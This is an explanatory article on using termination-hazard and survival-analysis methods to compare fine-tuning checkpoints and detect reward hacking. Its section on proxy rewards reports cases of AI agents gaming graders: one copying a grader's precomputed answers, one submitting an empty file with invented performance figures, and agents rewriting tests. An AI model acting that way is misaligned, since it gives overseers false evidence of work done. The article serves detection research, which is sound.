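# Using hazard models of termination to detect reward hacking during fine-tuning

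## How language models stop, and what fine-tuning can teach them

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on less data so that it answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems. Fine-tuning changes both what the model writes and where it stops. Developers mostly track changes in stopping by the average length of the model's responses. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study the timing of deaths and relapses, can describe stopping in more detail. Developers might use that description to detect when a model has learned to collect reward without doing the work they wanted, which is called reward hacking.

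### Generation and the end-of-sequence token

At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's prompt, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule draws one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The response ends when the sampling rule draws the end-of-sequence token (EOS), a vocabulary entry that stands for no text. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a response can otherwise end only when the model reaches the end of its context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once. In practice, operators usually set a lower limit, the cap, and a response that reaches it stops there even if it is unfinished.

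At every position, a language model assigns a probability to EOS just as it does to any other token, so it has no separate mechanism for stopping. Anyone who can see the token probabilities can read off the chance that the text ends at that position.

The sampling rule also affects where a response can stop. Many systems use top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest before drawing. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), a response could end only where EOS ranked among those k. If k is 50 and EOS ranks sixtieth at some position, no sampled response will stop there, even though the model gives EOS a small but nonzero probability. Comparing the stopping behavior of two checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) therefore requires sampling from both in the same way.

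In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and reward, and each complete attempt is called an episode. The environment normally ends the episode when the agent reaches the goal, fails or runs out of steps. A language model's episode ends when the model emits EOS. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the episode's length as something that "emerges from the model's own policy", which is the rule the model uses to pick its next token. Training adjusts this policy, so training can change when the model stops.

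### The methods of fine-tuning

Base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned, are bad at stopping. Lambert prompted one, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with text about an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the full range of fine-tuning, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

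A model usually learns to stop during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses, add special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each message ends, and train the model to predict the responses. In an exercise Lambert suggests, a one-billion-parameter base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers that finish with the end token.

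The examples can also teach a model to stop in the wrong place. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, describes machine translation systems that put too much probability on short outputs and stopped early. It also describes vision-language models, fine-tuned on long captions, that kept writing after they had covered everything in the picture. Neither case involved a reward, so a model can stop too early or too late for reasons unrelated to reward hacking.

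Preference tuning starts from judgments of which of two responses is better. In its older form, developers use these judgments to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score $r$. The training assumes that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The added layer often computes the score from the reward model's internal state at the EOS token.

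In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the language model close to its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model, to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO is much easier to implement and tune than RLHF, and it has become a standard alternative for models with public weights. Both reward models and DPO have a well-documented bias towards long responses.

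Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with a program, such as a unit test for code or a check that a math answer exactly matches the known one. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training, that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and RLVR teaches judgment.

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response $i$ receives an advantage, which measures how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

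$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The formula in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation gives every token of a response the same advantage. If one response out of four reaches the right answer, the update makes all its tokens, including EOS, more likely and the tokens of the other three less likely. When the correct response happens to be short, the update makes stopping at that point more likely, because the formula treats the stop the same way as the reasoning before it.

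### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

A reward model's score and a passed unit test are both proxy rewards. Developers train on them because they cannot directly measure what they care about, the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of what can go wrong. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ what it earns under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

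$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but is a loss. Their example is a robot cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the robot scores better by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two. Oddly, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe in this sense, because no pair of cleaning plans produces such a reversal.

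Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant, so very few proxies qualify. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find this too restrictive and define hacking by its result. They begin with a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Average speed, for example, is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. By their definition, hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes the negative of the true reward, which produces terrible behavior when used for training but which nobody would call a proxy.

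The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues seems more useful for work with checkpoints, since a checkpoint from before the training in question, called the reference checkpoint, can serve as the base policy. Ordinary usage is slightly wider than their definition. It counts gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward as reward hacking, even if the true reward only stays the same. The particular behavior that earns the proxy reward is called a shortcut.

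In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) find a gap between proxy and true reward under every current method of this kind. RLHF reduces many human values to one number. A verifier checks only the final answer, which leaves room for guesses and made-up reasoning. They describe the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common hack. At the far end of their scale, agents rewrite the tests that grade them. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), researchers should not pool such different mechanisms into one rate. The same caution seems right for detection, because there is little reason to expect padding an essay and tampering with a test to affect a model's stopping behavior in the same way.

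In an honest error, the model attempts the task and gets it wrong, which usually lowers its proxy reward. A model can also reward hack and still give a correct answer. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave AI agents tasks with loopholes and scored correctness and exploitation separately. One task was to extract certain IDs from a 50-megabyte log, which takes roughly eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, which counted as an exploit even though the answers were correct. DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitted an empty file in place of a trained classifier, along with invented performance figures, and passed every automatic check.

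Thaman also reports evidence that fine-tuning can teach models to exploit loopholes. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but V3 was then trained mainly with SFT and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models differ in their whole fine-tuning process, so the comparison cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

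When a model becomes more capable, proxy and true reward rise together. Distinguishing this from reward hacking requires a second measurement that the model has not had the chance to optimize. For coding agents, *SpecBench* (2026) uses held-out tests as that measurement. Both strong and weak models scored close to the maximum on the tests they could see. On the hidden tests, the weaker models scored well below the stronger ones, and even the strongest scored somewhat lower than on the visible tests.

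A style the user wanted is more of a problem for a method that looks at stopping, because some developers reward brevity on purpose. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reviews a technique called ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response longer than a cutoff and lowers the cutoff each round. A model trained this way stops earlier, as intended.

In one run in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Late in training, its average output length grew very rapidly and its reward dropped. The output then shrank to 9 tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), explanations similarly shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Both papers call this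 reward hacking because the models skipped the reasoning and went straight to the label. That is a problem if the developers wanted reasoning that people could inspect, but 9 tokens may be an efficient output if they wanted only correct labels. Response lengths can't settle which description applies, because they would be the same whatever the developers wanted.

### The proposal

Developers already watch response length during training. Version 0.22 of Hugging Face's trainer logs the mean length of all responses, the mean length of those that ended with EOS and the share that hit the length cap, and Verma puts length among the first things to check when a run becomes unstable. But the mean can stay the same while the distribution of lengths changes. If every response runs to 200 tokens, and after further training half of them stop at 50 and half at 350, the mean is 200 both times. The proposed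 method compares checkpoints by their termination hazard, the probability that a response ends at position $t$ given that it has not ended before $t$. In this example, the hazard goes from zero to one half at position 50 and from one to zero at position 200. A shortcut that lets a model finish early or rewards it for continuing might raise or lower the hazard at particular positions, which a comparison with the reference checkpoint would identify.

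Hazards reflect some changes that a mean does not, which follows from arithmetic. The claim that such a change points to reward hacking is empirical, and as of December 2026 no published study appears to have tested it.

The parts exist, but in separate papers. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates the EOS hazard at each position to predict output length in models that fill in a whole stretch of text over several passes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a hazard regression to relate the step at which agents end an episode to the model and the experimental conditions. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) separates correct, incorrect and interrupted responses under a token cap and treats them as competing risks, the statistical term for alternative ways something can end. Work on detecting reward hacking has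 used other signals. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tracks a model's internal activations during a response, and EleutherAI's blog post *reward hacking indicators* describes a method that samples possible exploits from a model during training, while their probability is still low.

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) comes closest to the proposal. Abahana compared successive checkpoints of small models, about the size of GPT-2, prompt by prompt. A transition counted as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while an outside AI judge's score fell, as real improvement if both rose, and as collapse if both fell. Under the most aggressive training setting, 37 of 256 transitions (14.45%) were hacking by this rule, though some may be noise because any drop in the judge's score was enough. In 3 of 12 settings, individual prompts showed hacking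 but the averages over all prompts did not. Abahana used response length only as one of several features, along with others such as repetition and the judges' earlier scores, in a model that predicts hacking before it happens. Training also capped every response at 96 new tokens, which cut off the longer ones before they would have ended on their own.

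## The termination hazard and what mean length hides

### Hazard, survival and mean length

Let $T$ be the length of a response in tokens, counting EOS, so that $T$ is also the position at which the response ends. The termination hazard at position $t$ is

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t).$$

The condition after the bar can make the hazard much larger than the share of all responses that end at a position. If 10 of 1,000 responses end at position 300, and only 50 were still running by then, the hazard is 20%, although only 1% of all responses end there.

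A response runs past position $t$ if it fails to end at every position up to and including $t$. The survival function is therefore a product:

$$S(t) = P(T > t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(i)\bigr), \qquad S(0) = 1.$$

The probability of ending exactly at $t$ is $S(t-1)\,h(t)$, the chance of getting that far multiplied by the chance of then stopping. The full set of hazards and the distribution of lengths can therefore each be computed from the other.

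The mean contains less information. It equals the sum of the survival probabilities:

$$E[T] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} t\,P(T=t) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} S(t).$$

The second equality comes from counting tokens by position instead of by response. Every response has a first token, a share $S(1)$ of responses have a second, a share $S(2)$ have a third, and so on, so the shares add up to the mean number of tokens per response. The mean is therefore the area under the survival curve, and curves of quite different shapes can have the same area under them.

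The simplest case is a constant hazard $p$. Then $S(t) = (1-p)^t$ and the mean length is $1/p$, so a hazard of 0.005 gives a mean of 200 tokens. A response that has run for 1,000 tokens still has 200 more to go on average, the same as one that has just begun.

### Two checkpoints with the same mean

Suppose the reference checkpoint and a tuned checkpoint each generate 1,000 responses to the same prompts, and every response ends within 400 tokens. The table groups the responses by length into bands of 100 tokens. A band's hazard is the number of responses that end in it divided by the number still running when the band begins.

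| Tokens | Reference: running | Reference: ended | Reference: hazard | Tuned: running | Tuned: ended | Tuned: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |
| 101–200 | 900 | 300 | 0.33 | 700 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 201–300 | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 600 | 200 | 0.33 |
| 301–400 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 1 |

If each response ends at the midpoint of its band, the mean length is 220 tokens for both checkpoints, even though their survival curves differ. After 100 tokens, 90% of the reference responses are still running, compared with 70% of the tuned ones. Both are at 60% after 200 tokens, and after 300 the reference is at 20% and the tuned checkpoint at 40%. The means match because mean length is the area under the survival curve, and the tuned curve gains as much area after 200 tokens as it loses before.

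The tuned checkpoint's hazard is three times the reference's in the first 100 tokens, less than half of it in the second band, and half of it in the third. Both hazards are 1 in the fourth band because no response ran past 400 tokens. These numbers could come from a model that had learned to guess quickly on some prompts and pad its answers to the rest, or from one that had learned which prompts need a long answer.

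The change can also be detected without hazards. A histogram would make it obvious, and the standard deviation rises from 90 tokens to 127. The 25th percentile moves from the second band to the first and the 75th from the third to the fourth, although the median stays in the third.

Researchers who study response length already examine more than the mean. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) found that the lengths of repeated responses to a single prompt often have a heavy tail, meaning that a few are very long. It therefore trains its predictor on the median or a histogram of the lengths of several responses. In *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to the lengths of GPT-4o's answers to general-knowledge questions.

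A fitted distribution also implies a hazard. For answers longer than about 109 words, Jiao and colleagues' formula gives a hazard of $1/(50.3 + 0.362\,y)$ per word, where $y$ is the number of words beyond that point. The hazard starts at about 2% and falls to about 1.2% a hundred words later.

The hazard shows where in the response a change occurred. If the reference checkpoint's hazard in the first band rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the other three hazards stay the same, the number of responses ending in each band goes from 100, 300, 400 and 200 to about 300, 233, 311 and 156. Every bar of the histogram changes, although the model stops at the same rates as before once it is past the first 100 tokens. The later bars shrink because fewer responses get that far, and the hazard corrects for this by dividing the endings in each band by the number of responses still running.

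In practice, it is not always clear where in the response the model's stopping behavior changed, because a checkpoint that finishes easy prompts sooner leaves a harder mix of prompts among the responses still running, and that alone can shift the later hazards. Hazards are also practical because the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, can estimate survival even when a length cap has cut some responses off.

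### Models that may never stop

$S(t)$ need not fall to zero. If it levels off at 0.3, 30% of responses never end. If the hazard is below 1 at every position, $S(t)$ tends to zero exactly when the hazards sum to infinity.

The proof uses the inequality $1-h \le e^{-h}$, which implies that survival is at most $e^{-(h(1)+\dots+h(t))}$. This bound goes to zero if the sum in the exponent grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then beyond some position the remaining hazards add up to a number $r$ smaller than 1. A response that gets that far stops with probability at most $r$, so it runs forever with probability at least $1-r$.

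Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give this condition for language models and call a model tight if it always stops. In one example, the probability of EOS after $k$ tokens is $1/(e^k+1)$, or 0.50, 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on. The model could stop at any position, but about 30% of its texts never end because the hazard shrinks too fast.

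In another example, the hazard at position $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, which also shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that every text ends. Survival is $S(t) = 1/(t+1)$. The mean length is the sum of these survival values, which diverges, so a model that is certain to stop can still have an infinite mean length.

Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can't fail in this way. Du and colleagues proved that any transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Its internal values stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, so the probability of EOS at each step stays above some positive floor, and the sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite. The floor may be extremely low, though, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a response will end within any practical limit.

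The theorem also assumes that the sampling rule draws from the model's full distribution. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model that would always stop under full sampling may never stop when the rule draws from only part of the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold $p$. Both can exclude EOS at every position, as can top-k sampling.

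Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and had it continue passages using greedy decoding. After 500 tokens, 37.9% of the continuations had not ended. They then built a version in which the probability of EOS can only rise as the text gets longer. All of its continuations ended within that limit, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

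Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, attribute that loss to the rule that the EOS probability can only rise. A text may end after "I am a boy" or continue with "and you are a girl", and if it continues, the probability of stopping should drop sharply. When they plotted the EOS probability of ordinary GPT-2 along real passages, it jumped where the text could end, such as after full stops, and then fell. Their design only requires the probability to stay above a slowly rising lower bound. It predicted text about as well as ordinary GPT-2 (a perplexity of 20.69 against 20.72).

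Fine-tuned chat models rarely have this problem. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, these models reached the length limit in 0.00% of cases in almost every setting. Reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, are more prone to it. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested openly available reasoning models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

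Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model it was trained to imitate. Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the gap to imperfect imitation. A low termination hazard late in a response can therefore come from a failure to learn rather than from reward.

### Counting endings and reading probabilities

The table above estimates the hazard by counting endings. The other way is to use the probability that the model gave to EOS. If $n$ responses are still running at position $t$, and the model gives EOS the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ in those $n$ texts, the model-read hazard is their average:

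$$\hat h(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

Both methods estimate the same quantity. Du and colleagues show that the chance of EOS at step $t$, given no earlier EOS, equals the model's EOS probability averaged over all unfinished texts it might have produced by then, each weighted by its probability.

Counting is noisier because it replaces each $p_i$ with the result of a single random draw, a 1 if the response ended and a 0 if it did not. For a fixed number of running responses, the variance of the counted hazard splits into two parts:

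$$\frac{h(1-h)}{n} = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n}.$$

The first part comes from the draw of the next token, and the second from the differences between texts. Reading the probabilities removes the first part, which statisticians call Rao–Blackwellization. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) used it to get steadier estimates of how far fine-tuning had moved a model. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses it to estimate the model's uncertainty about the next few tokens from only two to four sampled continuations.

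Reading the model's EOS probabilities helps less here the more sharply they vary between texts. Suppose 600 responses are running and the hazard is 0.005, so we expect about three endings at that position, give or take 1.7. If every text has an EOS probability of 0.005, reading the probabilities gives the hazard exactly. If 1% of the texts have a probability of one half and the rest have zero, reading them cuts the variance by about half. If EOS is always either certain or impossible, reading them doesn't help.

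Real models seem to differ greatly from the first case. Choi and colleagues saw the jumps after full stops, and *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) found a narrow peak of EOS probability where the reference text ended. The models in the 2026 paper write reports on chest X-rays and were trained specifically on when to stop.

The advantage can also disappear when an analyst adds up many positions. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gave a counterexample to Amini and colleagues' claim that the improved estimate of a whole-text quantity never has the higher variance. Stopping is a simple example. Every response ends exactly once, so the count of endings has no variance, but the model's EOS probabilities along a response add up to one only on average. With a constant hazard of 0.005, they add up to 0.25 for a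 50-token response and 3 for a 600-token response.

Reading is therefore better for single positions and narrow bands, while for wide bands it would be sensible to compute both. Re and colleagues still found large gains in most of their tests. Among the short token sequences whose frequencies they could estimate most reliably, the median reduction in variance was about 99%.

Sampling settings create a different problem, because the model's raw EOS probability may not be the chance that a response really stops. Temperature is a setting that raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results, so values of $\tau$ below 1 favor tokens that were already likely. Suppose the model gives a comma 0.6, EOS 0.3 and one other token 0.1:

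| Sampling rule | Actual chance of stopping |
|---|---|
| Full sampling, temperature 1 | 0.30 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Top-p with $p = 0.8$ | 0.33 |
| Top-p with $p = 0.5$ | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 |

An analyst who averages the raw value of 0.3 would get the hazard wrong in four of the five cases. Applying the sampling rule to the probabilities before averaging them avoids this error. The responses must also be generated with the same settings, because the settings affect what the model writes before the position in question.

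Decoding settings can have a large effect on when a model stops. In Choi and colleagues' tests of ordinary GPT-2, 27% of continuations had not ended after 1,000 tokens under greedy decoding, compared with 25% under top-p sampling with $p = 0.2$ and 14% with $p = 0.4$. Under top-k sampling with $k = 2$, all of them had ended. For GPT-4o, however, Jiao and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved the center of their fitted length distribution only from 25.6 to 26.2 words.

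Some researchers measure EOS probabilities along a fixed text instead of the model's own responses. *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on dialogue for autism intervention, lets each model continue past the end of a reference answer and tracks the probability of EOS at each further step. It then plots the share of cases in which that probability has not yet exceeded a threshold, a kind of survival curve. When two checkpoints are given the same text, any gap in EOS probability on it must come from the checkpoints themselves, rather than from differences in what they would have written. But this doesn't measure the hazard of either model's own responses, since neither might ever have produced that text.

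### Existing uses of the hazard

Researchers have mostly modeled stopping in this way to save computing resources. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Fuel Gauge*, wanted to predict how long a reasoning model would think before answering. They treat the end of the reasoning as a first arrival time: at each step the model either emits the token that closes the reasoning or emits something else, and the length is the number of steps until the closing token first arrives. This is the same model of stopping as above, with the closing token in place of EOS. (Their printed formula for the mean multiplies in one survival factor too many, since a chain that ends at step $n$ has survived only $n-1$ steps.)

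They point out that the formula can't predict the length in advance, because each probability depends on text the model has not yet written. They trained a very small network on 200 examples of reasoning to estimate, from the model's internal state, what share of the text is still to come. The network's output, which they call the fuel level, should fall in a straight line from 1 to 0, and extending the line to zero gives the predicted length. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the relative error for Qwen3-8B was 0.27, against 0.50 for always guessing the average length. A server that used the predictions to reserve memory made about 40 reservations per response instead of 533.

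Yang and colleagues also tried using the probability of the closing token to estimate how much of the response was left. This failed because the probability stayed close to zero until the model was about to stop. So a low hazard at one point in a response indicates little about how soon the response will end. The model's internal state seems to hold more information about that.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of remaining tokens with a simple linear formula. When a model wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, the estimate jumped by more than 70 tokens on average. Yang and colleagues describe the length of reasoning as a Bernoulli process, which strictly means a constant hazard. Their own results count against that, because under a constant hazard the expected remaining length would never change and they would have had nothing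 to track.

*Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* is closer to the formulas in this section. The diffusion models it covers normally start from a row with far more blank positions than the answer needs. The method runs the model once on the blank row, takes the EOS probability at each position as the hazard there, multiplies out the survival function, and sums it to get an expected length. The model then generates its answer in a row of that length.

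On five reasoning and coding benchmarks, generation became 3.1 to 6.6 times faster, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Giving every problem in a benchmark the same average length instead lowered accuracy by up to 3.2 points, most clearly on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks.

Taking those EOS probabilities as hazards is a rough approximation. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested LLaDA, one of the same models, and found that in all but 0.7% of its answers, every position after the first end token also held an end token. The probability of an end token at position 300 of a blank row should then be the chance that the answer has ended by position 300, which is at least as high as the hazard there and usually much higher. Using it as the hazard should therefore make the predicted lengths too short, although they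 were evidently long enough for these benchmarks.

*Sampler Drift and Learning Error* also shows how training can change survival in a diffusion model that fills in up to $n$ positions at once and then learns from its own output, with no real data. If the chance of stopping does not depend on the text's content, one round of perfect learning can reduce survival to the end of a block from $S$ to $S^n$ at worst. With $n = 4$, a survival of 0.9 could fall to 0.66. The model would then stop earlier even though no reward had favored short answers.

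## Responses cut off at the limit

A response that reaches the cap has no natural ending to count, and a low cap can affect most of a sample. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, under caps from 8 to 1,024 tokens. Raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens reduced the share of responses cut off from 59.2% to 0.2% and increased accuracy from 51.55% to 93.18%. The model was the same each time, so the low score came from the cap. Someone comparing the response lengths of two checkpoints can likewise mistake an effect of the cap for a difference between the models.

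### Censoring and the Kaplan–Meier estimator

If a response is cut off at a cap of 512 tokens, its natural length is more than 512, but the exact length is unknown. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. For a natural length $T$ and a cap $C$, the record contains only $\min(T, C)$ and, ideally, a note of whether the response ended by itself. Without the note, a response that finished exactly at the cap looks the same as one that was cut off there. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* uses records that lack this note, so it treats every response that reached the cap as censored.

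The Kaplan–Meier estimator (1958) handles censored responses by including each one up to the point where it was cut off. Dropping these responses or treating them as if they had ended at the cap is easy, but either method makes responses look shorter than they are.

The estimator follows from the hazards. A response that ended at position $T$ has probability $S(T-1)\,h(T)$, and one cut off at $C$ has probability $S(C)$. Let $n_t$ be the number of responses observed at position $t$, and $d_t$ the number that ended there. Because $S$ is itself a product of factors $1-h(i)$, multiplying the probabilities of all responses together and grouping the factors by position gives

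$$L = \prod_t h(t)^{d_t}\,\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)^{n_t-d_t}.$$

Each factor is largest when $h(t) = d_t/n_t$, the share of the observed responses that ended at that position. Putting these hazards into the formula for survival gives the estimator:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Suppose five responses have recorded lengths of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 400 tokens, the cap cut off those at 150 and 250, and we want to estimate the share of responses that end within 200 tokens. Dropping the two cut-off responses gives 2 out of 3, or 67%. Counting them as complete gives 3 out of 5, or 60%. Under Kaplan–Meier, one of five responses ended at 100, and one of the three still observed ended at 200, so the estimated probability of running past 200 tokens is $\frac45 \times \frac23 = 0.53$, and the share ending within 200 is 47%. In effect, the method assumes that the response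 cut off at 150 would have continued like the three that outlasted it.

### A simulation on chat data

Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, tested the three approaches on a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Nagpal treated the last reply in each conversation as the response and everything before it as the prompt, then simulated a 512-token limit on the two combined by cutting off any response that exceeded it. For example, a 400-token prompt left room for 112 tokens of response. Because the full replies were available, Nagpal could check each estimate against the true share of replies with at most 256 tokens.

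| Share of responses within 256 tokens | Training split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| Dropping cut-off responses | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| Counting them as complete | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.480 | 0.466 |

Kaplan–Meier came closest to the true value on both splits. Dropping the cut-off responses did worst because it removed long responses from the sample. The true values are identical for the two splits, which may be a mistake, since the other estimates differ noticeably between them. Even if it is, Kaplan–Meier would still be much closer than the other methods on the training split.

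### One common cap

Nagpal's result depends on the prompt and response sharing one window. A response is cut off before its 256th token only if its prompt is longer than 256 tokens, and these conversations are the only reason that counting cut-off responses as complete gave the wrong value at 256 tokens. If every response had been allowed 300 tokens regardless of prompt length, the same method would have given the true value.

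This holds for any cap that is the same for every response. Below the cap, responses leave the sample only by ending, so $n_{t+1} = n_t - d_t$. Each factor $1-d_t/n_t$ is then $n_{t+1}/n_t$, and the product collapses:

$$\hat S(t) = \frac{n_2}{n_1}\cdot\frac{n_3}{n_2}\cdots\frac{n_{t+1}}{n_t} = \frac{n_{t+1}}{n_1}.$$

When all responses have the same cap, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at any position $t$ below it equals a plain count of the share of responses still running after $t$. There are no observations beyond the cap for either method to use.

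In Verma's experiment, a plain count of the responses cut off at each cap gives the survival function at that position. The share cut off was 0.991 at 128 tokens, 0.592 at 256, 0.030 at 512 and 0.002 at 1,024. So about 40% of the responses that ran past 128 tokens ended by 256, and about 95% of those that ran past 256 ended by 512. But the experiment can't show whether the last 0.2% would have ended at 1,100 tokens or continued to 10,000.

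The correction matters when caps vary, which happens with shared windows and also when an analyst pools responses from different stages of training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a project, DeepScaleR, that raised its limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. Pooling responses across those stages would mix different checkpoints as well as different caps, and Kaplan–Meier only accounts for the caps.

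### When the cap depends on the response

When caps vary, the Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that a response's cap is independent of the length the response would reach without a cap. Among responses still running at a given position, those cut off there must have the same distribution of remaining lengths, had they not been capped, as those that continue.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate can be badly wrong if the room left for a response is related to the length it would naturally reach. Suppose 100 short prompts leave room for 400 tokens and get 300-token responses, while 100 long prompts leave room for 100 tokens and would get 150-token responses. Half of all the responses would naturally end within 200 tokens. But half are cut off at 100 tokens and the rest end at 300, so the estimated share ending within 200 tokens is 0%. If the long prompts would get the 300-token responses and the short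 prompts get the 150-token ones, the true share is still half, but the estimate is 100%.

The assumption is doubtful in Nagpal's design, because prompt length sets the cap and may also affect how much longer a response would have run. Both Kaplan–Meier estimates were too low, by 0.011 and 0.025, which made responses look slightly too long. That would happen if responses to long prompts tended to end sooner than others that had reached the same length. This explanation is a guess, because Nagpal doesn't report how prompt and response lengths were related. Nagpal also reports no margin of error, so chance could account for part of the gap.

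Statisticians call this problem informative censoring, because the cutoff itself carries information about how long the response would have been. A training method can cause it by design. *ESPO* (2026) describes one that stops a response early when the model's own token probabilities suggest that it is going wrong. In the experiments, the model still wrote each response to its end, but training ignored everything after the stopping point, so both the natural and shortened lengths were available. The natural lengths averaged about the same as under ordinary PPO, while the shortened ones averaged much less. There is no reason to expect Kaplan–Meier to recover the natural lengths from the shortened ones, because the training method stops responses based on how they are going.

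Grouping responses by prompt length before estimating can reduce the bias, but only for response lengths up to the smallest cap in each group. For comparing checkpoints, it is simpler to give every response the same output cap, in a window large enough for the longest prompt plus that cap. The analyst can usually do this because they control generation.

### Averages under a cap

Even a common cap can distort a comparison of means. Apply a cap of 300 tokens to the two example checkpoints from the previous section, which had the same mean length but different hazards:

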